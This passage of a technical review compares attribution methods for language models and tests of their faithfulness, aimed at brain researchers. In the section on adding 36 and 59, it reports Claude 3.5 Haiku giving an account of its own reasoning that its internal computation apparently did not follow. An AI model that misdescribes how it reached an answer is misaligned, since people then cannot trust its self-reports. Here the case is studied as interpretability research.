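SmoothGrad does little better here. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a + b falls below 1 about once in 5,000 samples, so each word scores about 0.0002. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises the score to about 0.08.

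Erasing "doctor" leaves f(0, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change. The same happens with "nurse", and both words score 0.

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together, and the output grows until they reach 0.5 and then stays at 1. Each gradient is therefore 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, which gives both words 0.5. With only five equally spaced steps, however, the approximation that Sundararajan and colleagues describe gives each word 0.4, so the scores leave out a fifth of the output.

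Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two orders in which "doctor" and "nurse" can be added. The word added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word scores 0.5.

| Method | What it needs | Score for each word | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | One gradient calculation | 0 | No | No |
| Gradient × input | One gradient calculation | 0 | No | Yes |
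| SmoothGrad | Gradients for many noisy copies | Almost 0 | No | Yes |
| One-word erasure | One extra run per word | 0 | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | A reference and gradients at many steps | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values | A reference and runs with many combinations of words | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns refer to properties defined below, and to the scores before researchers take any further norm.

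All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The gradients are 0 because small changes to the input don't affect the output, and the erasure scores are 0 because removing either word alone doesn't change it. The scores of 0.5 divide the whole change in output from the reference equally between the two words. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether the model "used" the word "doctor" has to decide which of these measures is relevant.

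The scores also depend on the reference. If it already contains "nurse", the output starts at 1 and stays there, so integrated gradients and Shapley values give both words 0, even though the model and the sentence have not changed.

The methods also disagree when an output requires both words. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(a, b), whose output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, because a is smaller all along the path between those points. Shapley values give a and b 0.5 each, because neither can raise the output without the other. Erasure gives each of them 1, because removing either reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values here "somewhat subjective".

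*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that helps explain such disagreements. It treats eight attribution methods, including gradient × input, erasure and integrated gradients, as ways of approximating a complicated model with a simple one. The methods differ in which variations of the input they cover and how they measure how well the simple model fits. A simple model that fits well for tiny changes to a sentence may fit badly when whole words are removed.

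### Completeness and linearity

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test of attribution scores that could distinguish between the effects of altering the data, strange behaviour by the model, and faults in the attribution method. They therefore started from axioms, properties they thought any good method should have.

One is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output:

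sum of scores = F(x) − F(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. If the output rises by 1 and "key" scores 0.3, the method assigns 0.3 of the rise to "key". Without completeness, a score of 0.3 might be useful only for ranking words. In the hospital example, the erasure scores add up to 0 although the output rose by 1. With min(a, b), they add up to 2.

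Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete, but the original completeness theorem for integrated gradients was too broad. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers had shown the theorem to be false for some functions. It holds for smooth functions, and for functions of limited steepness that have a gradient at almost every point on the path.

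Taking a norm breaks completeness. In the two-token example, the scores added up to a change of −4, but the L1 norms add up to 10. Adding the scores with their signs preserves completeness, so Proietti and colleagues consider it a suitable way to turn integrated gradients into word scores.

Linearity requires that if a model's output is a weighted sum of other models' outputs, each word's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those models. All the word-level methods above satisfy this except the gradient norm. For example, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = −x each have a gradient norm of 1, but their sum is always 0, so its gradient norm is 0 rather than the 2 that linearity requires.

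Another axiom, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls "dummy", requires a score of 0 for any input that never affects the output. But a word can also score 0 in a model that depends on it, as the hospital example shows.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores. This suits an engineer who wants to know which inputs matter, but it is less useful to a neuroscientist who wants to know how the model works, because such a method, like erasure, can't distinguish between networks that reach the same outputs by different steps. Conductance can, because it depends on the internal units, but researchers then have to show that those units correspond to something in the brain.

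The axioms don't determine a single method either. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that satisfies their axioms and always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But they acknowledge that methods that average over several paths, including Shapley values, can also satisfy the axioms. Two methods that satisfy the axioms can therefore disagree, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do for min(a, b).

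### What the scores can't reveal about small changes

Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores can satisfy completeness and linearity and still not reliably predict how the model would respond to a small change to the input.

People often use attribution scores to predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, and a doctor might want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark on the X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

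Integrated gradients can give an input the same score in two models that respond differently to a small change in it. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B starts at 0, rises linearly to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. With a reference of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs go from 0 to 1, so both models get a score of 1. In model B, the gradient is 4 for the first half of the path and −2 for the second, which averages 1. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

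Any complete method must give the same result, because with one input the score has to equal the whole change in output. The gradient at the input is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so it does distinguish them. But in the hospital example, the gradient was zero for two words that together raised the output from 0 to 1.

A score of zero can mislead in the same way. Suppose model C's output is 1 at the reference, x = 0, falls to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and returns to 1 at the input, x = 1. A complete method gives x a score of 0 because the output is the same at the reference and the input. But the output is rising at x = 1, so a small change in x would alter it.

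Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general theorem by imagining a user who sees only the scores and has to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input. For example, the output might rise with a feature or fall with it. They consider how often the user recognises a rising model and how often the user recognises a falling one, in each case for the model on which the user does worst. If the scores come from a complete and linear method, then

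chance of recognising a rising model + chance of recognising a falling model ≤ 1

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while a perfect user would get 2. By the theorem, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. The reference must include values outside the range of changes that interest the user, and the set of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption, but a set of only linear models doesn't. A linear model responds the same way everywhere, so its scores do reveal how it behaves near the input.

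Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing a misleading model. They start with any behaviour near the input and any score. They keep that behaviour fixed and change the function further away until its output at the reference has the value that completeness requires for the chosen score. If the output at the input is 1 and the chosen score is 0.2, the output at the reference must be 0.8. For a model with several features, they sum separate functions, one per feature, and linearity lets them adjust each one independently. They can therefore give a rising model and a falling model identical scores.

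Taking the norm of the scores afterwards doesn't avoid the problem, because if two models have identical scores, the norms of those scores are identical too.

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the range of changes is small enough. This helps less with language than with images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but words have separate embeddings, and a tiny change to the embedding for "key" doesn't produce another word. The gradient may therefore accurately describe how the model responds to inputs that no reader or listener could encounter.

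### How far the theorems reach

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist within a rich set, but it doesn't show that training usually produces them, so Model B might be very rare among trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this objection with a result about averages and with experiments.

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate their result about averages with simple models such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference is an equal mixture of 0.8 and −0.8. When a = 1, the output at the input is 0 and the average output at the reference is 0.64, so a complete method gives a score of −0.64. But the gradient at the input is 1, so the output is rising there. With this reference, the score has the wrong sign for about 31 per cent of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove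 a more general version in which the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. That is better than guessing, but a high error rate for such simple functions.

In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three collections of images. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. The task was to tell from the scores whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The experiments didn't include language models, so they don't show how often the problem arises when models predict words.

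The theorem also applies only to particular tasks. It allows integrated gradients to correctly divide up the change in output between a reference and an input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) overstate the result in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that these properties don't guarantee reliable answers to questions about changes near the input.

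Sarpong and Commey argue more convincingly that every attribution method makes assumptions. They want researchers to report choices such as the reference, the path and how they represent missing features. For brain studies, this would make it easier to see whether two sets of scores differ because of the models or because of how researchers calculated the scores.

The theorem doesn't directly cover every way of scoring words, because its proof assumes that features vary continuously, as the numbers in an embedding do. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a word that can only be present or absent has just two, so it can't change by a small amount. Erasure directly measures the effect of removing the word from an otherwise intact sentence, but not the effect of replacing it with another word.

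Bilodeau and colleagues discuss two other theorems that place different limits on attribution. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved that methods whose scores vary continuously can fail to show how to change a model's decision when the input is close to the boundary between two decisions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that for methods based on altering the input, there is always some neighbourhood in which the scores don't match the model's behaviour.

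None of these results prevents researchers from finding out how a model responds by running it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a simple procedure can detect whether a feature matters. It tries n random values of the feature and checks whether the output changes. If the feature can change the output by at least ε within a distance δ, and L is the greatest possible steepness of the model, then

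chance of detecting the effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The procedure never reports an effect where there is none. Suppose the steepness is at most 1 and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Five runs then give a 92 per cent chance of success. The number of runs needed rises quickly when features can act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed for a success rate above 90 per cent.

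A researcher could query a language model directly by replacing "key" with "phone", "letter" or "hammer" and measuring the probability of "pocket" each time. The outputs would show how the model responds to those replacements, so the researcher would not need to infer this from an attribution score.

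## Tests of whether attributions match what the model computes

Replacing "key" with "phone" shows how a model responds to one change in one sentence. A story has too many words to check by hand, so researchers also need automated tests. Most of these alter the text or the model, then check whether the output or the scores change as they should if the scores are faithful.

### Deleting words and keeping them

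To measure comprehensiveness, researchers delete the words with the highest scores and record how far the probability of the model's original output falls. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those words and delete the rest:

comprehensiveness = P(output | whole text) − P(output | text without the top words)

sufficiency = P(output | whole text) − P(output | top words only)

Suppose a model gives "pocket" a probability of 0.6, and an attribution method ranks "put" and "key" highest. If deleting those two words lowers the probability to 0.2, comprehensiveness is 0.4. If keeping only those two lowers it to 0.5, sufficiency is 0.1. Faithful attributions should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores. Both scores depend on how many words researchers delete, so researchers usually average them over several proportions.

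DeYoung and colleagues made these measures standard in 2020 with ERASER, a collection of language tasks in which people had marked the words that justified each answer. Researchers could test an explanation's plausibility by comparing it with the human markings, and its faithfulness by deleting words.

A poor result doesn't always mean the scores are wrong. In the hospital example, deleting either "doctor" or "nurse" had no effect because the other word was enough. Deletion tests also favour erasure methods, because those methods score words by deleting them.

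### Text unlike anything in training

Deletion tests, like all tests that remove part of the input, share a weakness with erasure scores. The model was trained on very little text with words missing, so deleting "put" and "key" may lower the probability of "pocket" because the remaining text is unusual rather than because those words were important.

To test whether attributions match what a network computes, researchers need a network whose workings they already know. Training one on data with a known pattern doesn't guarantee that, because the network may use only part of the pattern. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on pictures in which objects at the centre and objects at the edges both indicated the answer. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edges.

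They therefore built networks by setting every weight by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It counts the pixels of several colours in a picture and picks the most common one. Every pixel of those colours affects the result equally and the background has no effect, so the correct attribution is known in advance.

Integrated gradients failed the test with a black reference image, which is a common default. It passed when the reference matched the pictures' true background, an almost black grey. Nobody knows what the true background would be for a sentence. A version of SHAP found the right pixels but did not reliably show whether they raised or lowered the output.

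Zhang, Li and colleagues then made a second version of the network that behaved unpredictably when a picture contained an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might. They ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer, then by the usual tests, and compared the rankings. For the deletion test, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 in the well-behaved network and 0.47 in the unpredictable one. For the insertion test, which restores pixels in order of their scores, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02, so in the more realistic network the test's ranking gave almost no indication of which methods were better.

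These were small image networks without attention, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. But the tests were far from perfect even with familiar inputs.

### Softer changes, and how much text is left

Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler test in 2024. Instead of deleting the top words outright, they treat each score as a probability. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in nine out of ten random versions of the text, and in the tenth the researchers set its embedding to zero. They then measure how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved, using a distance that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap):

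soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀

D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. D_keep is the distance when high-scoring words tend to be kept, and D_remove is the distance when they tend to be removed. Higher scores are better on both measures. If D₀ is 0.8 and D_keep is 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, which usually brings the model's prediction closer to its original one. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while four gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. The random scores reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, and none of the established methods in that comparison scored above 0.089. The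 test therefore ranked random scores, which contain no information about the model, above integrated gradients.

To make every method keep the same amount of text, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, which changes their average but not their order. For example, squaring 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, and the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.36. They choose the power that gives the target average, repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 per cent, and combine the results.

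Huang and Chan tested seven established methods on two language models, Llama and Mistral, with five datasets. Random scores now came last on average for sufficiency on both models. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the seven methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods did better than random only when more than half the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. The second explanation would undermine a claim that "key" mattered most, since that claim depends on the top of the ranking.

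Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. They acknowledge that it produces evenly graded scores, which suit this type of test, and may do less well on tests that depend on the order of a few top words. They also acknowledge that a text with some of its embeddings set to zero is still unlike natural text.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, separate the two things that can go wrong in these tests. They call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input or the model, within a stated tolerance ξ:

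|actual change in output − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ

The first condition is accuracy, which means that the score correctly predicts how the model's output changes when the input changes. If the score for "key" implies that removing it will lower the logit of "pocket" by 2, and the logit falls by 1.9, the error is 0.1. The second condition is validity, which means that training has prepared the model for the changed input. An erasure score can be perfectly accurate but fail on validity, because erasing a word can leave text that training has not prepared the model for.

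Madsen and colleagues argue that standard methods can't guarantee both agreement and validity. Gradients can fail on agreement because they may not predict the effect of removing a word. SHAP and erasure can fail on validity because the model usually wasn't trained on the blanks they use. In their view, measuring the effect of a word's absence isn't meaningful when the model hasn't been trained to handle missing words.

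They address this by training a model, Steerling-8B, that can handle missing words. During training, they replaced random tokens in each text with a special mask token, and the model learned to fill in the missing tokens. Masking "key" therefore gives it a familiar kind of input. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

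This doesn't fix scores already calculated for GPT-2, which was trained without masks. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on masked text would change the model that researchers wanted to explain. A mask also indicates that a word belongs in the gap, so masking "key" measures the effect of hiding which word was there rather than the effect of removing it.

### Attention weights and the disagreement problem

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed the use of attention weights as ready-made attribution scores, partly because very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of other possible weights doesn't make the model's actual weights meaningless, and that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation.

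Attention weights can mislead partly because the model multiplies each weight by a list of numbers from the corresponding word, so a word with a large weight but small numbers contributes little. Many later methods combine attention with gradients for this reason. Yet raw attention did about as well as integrated gradients on sufficiency in Huang and Chan's corrected tests, averaging 0.493 compared with 0.504 on one model and 0.461 compared with 0.458 on the other.

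Popular attribution methods often rank different features highest for the same prediction, and the people who use them have no principled way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Even when several methods agree on a score, that agreement alone does not show that the score is trustworthy.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this idea on the internal features of GPT-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote the activations of one layer as a combination of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction using SHAP,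 integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input.

To find out what the features did, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed them one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far each change shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful". With a nonlinear probe, the three attribution methods' rankings of 116 features had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The scores did not help predict whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

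The methods could be expected to agree, since they all explained the same probe and compared its input with the same kind of reference. Their poor match with GPT-2 is partly due to the study's design. The scores explained the probe, whereas the interventions changed the language model, and a feature may matter to one and not the other. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because researchers use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model.

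Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP usually scored the changed features above the unchanged ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, was 0.792, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of these deletions. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect.

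The experiments covered one model, one layer and one task. If the result holds in other models, layers and tasks, a high score is stronger evidence that a feature matters than a low score is evidence that it doesn't.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another test keeps the text the same and randomises the model's weights. If an attribution method gives much the same scores before and after, the scores can't depend on anything the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to image networks in 2018 and found that some methods still highlighted sensible-looking regions after randomisation.

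A network's design can favour recent words whatever its weights, and a score that reflects this is faithful even if it stays the same after the weights are randomised. The randomisation test can therefore show whether a score depends on what the model learned, but it can't distinguish a method artefact from a model quirk that comes from the architecture.

Probes have a similar weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish any layer's results from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

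A probe can succeed even on a random network, because the network gives "excellent" and "dreadful" different embeddings, and traces of them survive the random layers. The probe can then learn which traces tend to occur in positive reviews. Since the probe did the learning, we can infer little from its success about what BERT does with the words.

Training made more difference in two other experiments. In one, probes identified parts of speech better from the middle layers of BERT than from the random networks, though this lead was much smaller than their lead over a simple baseline. In the other, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia, another language model. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent and trained layers raised it slightly, so most of the information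 was already in the embeddings.

Sparse autoencoders can mislead in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features from the same model. Random autoencoders in that study also did as well as fully trained ones on some common tests.

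*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making random networks part of a formal test. Researchers choose a measure of how good an explanation is, such as the correlation between attribution scores and the effects of real interventions. They calculate it for the trained model and for B random versions, then work out

p = (1 + number of random versions that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

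If 3 out of 100 random versions match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty versions can be enough for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not require much compute.

Besides comparing a model with a random network, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained model to find out when a pattern appeared. The paper also recommends reporting how much an explanation varies with the choice of texts, random starting points and settings. When several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting them all.

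For attribution scores, this test has a narrow scope. The scores could also predict the effects of interventions very well in a random network, especially if its behaviour is simple. This would not make the scores unfaithful, but their accuracy would then be no evidence that the trained model had learned anything interesting.

### Attribution graphs

A score for "key" doesn't show the steps by which the model gets from "key" to "pocket". In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for mapping these steps in *Circuit Tracing*. Individual units in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP sublayers from features that are easier to label. They then substitute these features for the MLP sublayers to create a replacement model.

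The replacement model only approximates the original. For an 18-layer language model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to the replacement model and fix its attention weights at their values in the original model. The error terms are the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original MLP sublayers. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. The error terms are also specific to the prompt, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match doesn't extend to any other input.

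With the attention weights fixed, each feature's direct influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. An attribution graph maps these influences from the input words to the output. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

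Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", as well as a shortcut that bypassed "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the path in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

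The researchers used the same approach to study rhyme. Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the line began. Changing those features at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

Some of these checks are weaker than others because the technique holds the activations before a chosen layer at set values, which guarantees that certain predicted effects will appear in those activations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They treat the graphs as hypotheses and say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they can't show how often a graph is right.

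### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit from 6 and 9. If the estimate is within five of the right answer and the last digit is 5, the only possible answer is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph contained no such procedure, so if the graph is right, Claude's explanation was unfaithful, though highly plausible. Claude probably gave this explanation because it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, but had to develop its own way of producing the answer.

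Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of how three other models add. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and propose that the models add by combining the two numbers' positions on it, much like turning the hands of a clock. On a clock with ten hours, nine hours after six is five, which gives the last digit of 36 + 59. Changing the spiral representations affected the models' arithmetic, so they play a part in the computation.

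The two accounts may be compatible, since they concern different models, and one describes which quantities a model computes while the other describes how a model represents them. But they also show that researchers using different methods can reach explanations that are hard to compare, even for simple addition.

### What later work shows about the graphs

Error terms are the most obvious gap in an attribution graph, because nobody can label what passes through them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this gap for four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. In the best design, about 90 per cent of the influence reaching a typical node came from nodes that researchers can inspect, but only 62 per cent of the influence that travelled from the input words to the output avoided error terms. Small gaps compound along a path. If each of five steps is 90 per cent free of error terms, the whole path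 is about 59 per cent free of them.

Another gap is that the method fixes the attention weights, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the language model completed the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", yet "National" had very little influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affected attention. This matters for comparisons with people because linking "her" to "Anna" may also depend on where the model directs its attention.

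A graph can also pass a test and still be incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input, either 0 or 1, is copied to two units, A and B, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who thinks that only A matters can switch off B and find that the output is still always correct, but a researcher who thinks that only B matters would get the same result by switching off A. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help to choose between them.

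Researchers can rule out both the A-only and B-only explanations by setting each unit to a value it wouldn't normally have. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the B-only explanation can't account for. The corresponding test of B rules out the A-only explanation. Replacing "Texas" with "California" is this kind of test, so it is more informative than suppressing "Texas". In a large model, though, researchers don't know in advance which parts to set.

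Some later studies have made the predictions easier to prove wrong. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains, Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning a rhyme only if it represents the rhyming word before producing it and that representation affects what it writes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, so researchers can now try the method on a model often used in brain studies.

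The interventions support particular paths in particular prompts, but they don't show that attributions match the model's computation in general. The error terms and fixed attention weights also leave much of that computation unexplained. The term "attribution graph" has another meaning in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, where Walker and Ewetz (2025) use it for graphs that trace how a prompt and earlier parts of a model's answer influence later parts. They don't present these graphs as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

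### Which claims the scores can support

Whether an attribution is good enough depends on the claim a researcher wants to make, and each kind of claim needs its own check.

| Claim about the model | Suitable check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing "key" would change the prediction | Try several natural replacements | What would happen with no word there |
| "Key" matters more than most other words | Delete and keep words, with equal amounts of text left and random scores for comparison | Whether strange text caused the change |
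| The scores reflect something the model learned | Repeat the analysis with random weights | Whether the scores are faithful |
| The model goes through a particular internal step | Suppress the step and swap in another, then observe the output | Whether other paths lead to the same output |
| "Key" played no part | Remove it together with other words, in many combinations | Combinations that nobody tried |

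The last claim is the hardest to support because a low score can also mean that another word does the same job, that the gradient is flat, or that the effect is spread over many features. A high score followed by a clear change in the output is much better evidence, as long as the model can still process the changed text normally.

Regressions that predict brain recordings use the attribution scores for every word in a story, so a few successful interventions can't establish that the scores as a whole are faithful. Researchers would have to test the same model, story and version of the scoring method that they used in the regression. Even a small change, such as taking the norm of the scores instead of their sum, produces different numbers that need their own test.

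## Why an accurate account of a model may not be an account of language or the mind

Suppose an attribution method passes every test, and "key" contributes to the model's prediction of "pocket" exactly as its score implies. The score is then accurate about the model, but it may still be a poor guide to English, because other words could predict "pocket" just as well. It may also be a poor guide to how a listener understands the sentence, because the listener may not have used "key" at all. Similarly, a perfect account of the two paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59 wouldn't explain arithmetic or how children do sums.

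### Two words that never appear apart

Suppose "Burkina" and "Faso" always appear together in the text a model learns from. Let x₁ represent "Burkina" and x₂ represent "Faso", on a scale where each is 1 when the word is present and averages 0 over all the text. The model's output is its confidence that the text will mention Ouagadougou, the country's capital:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

This model uses "Burkina" and ignores "Faso". In a passage about the country, x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the output is 1, compared with an average of 0.

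To use Shapley values to divide this rise between the words, researchers have to decide what the output is when they have added only one word. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this.

Interventional Shapley values fix the added word and let the other vary independently, even if this creates combinations that never occur. Adding "Burkina" raises the expected output from 0 to 1, while adding "Faso" changes nothing because the model doesn't use it, so "Burkina" scores 1 and "Faso" scores 0.

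Observational Shapley values account for the words that normally accompany the added word. Text that contains "Faso" also contains "Burkina", so adding either word first raises the expected output to 1, and then adding the other changes nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two possible orders, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5).

Chen and colleagues describe the interventional values as true to the model and the observational values as true to the data. The difference is clearer with several models that make the same predictions:

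| Model | Output when both words are present | Interventional scores | Observational scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| g = x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| h = 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1 | (3, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) |

These models make the same predictions for every text in which the words appear together or not at all, so no test on such text can distinguish them. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives an equally accurate model. The interventional scores change with the weights, but the observational scores don't, because observational scores depend only on a model's predictions for realistic text.

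Observational scores can therefore give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from about 25,500 people to predict who would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index wasn't in the model, so its interventional score was zero. It still had a nonzero observational score because it was correlated with features the model did use.

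The better version depends on the purpose. In a second experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then changed up to ten of them to the average value, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores has no effect. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan from this bank needs scores that are true to the model.

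For a third experiment, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a type of linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it depended less on which gene the model used. It did so by sharing credit among correlated genes, including some that had no effect. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory, but it doesn't identify which ones cause the response.

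The gradient, integrated gradients and erasure scores for f, with 0 as the reference, are also (1, 0). These methods, which brain researchers have borrowed, are true to the model in this sense. A listener who has learned from similar text might rely on "Burkina", on "Faso" or on both, and the model's reliance on one word is no evidence of which of these the listener does. The observational scores don't help, because (0.5, 0.5) means the words carry the same information, not that the listener gives them equal weight. A listener may think of the capital after hearing only "Burkina".

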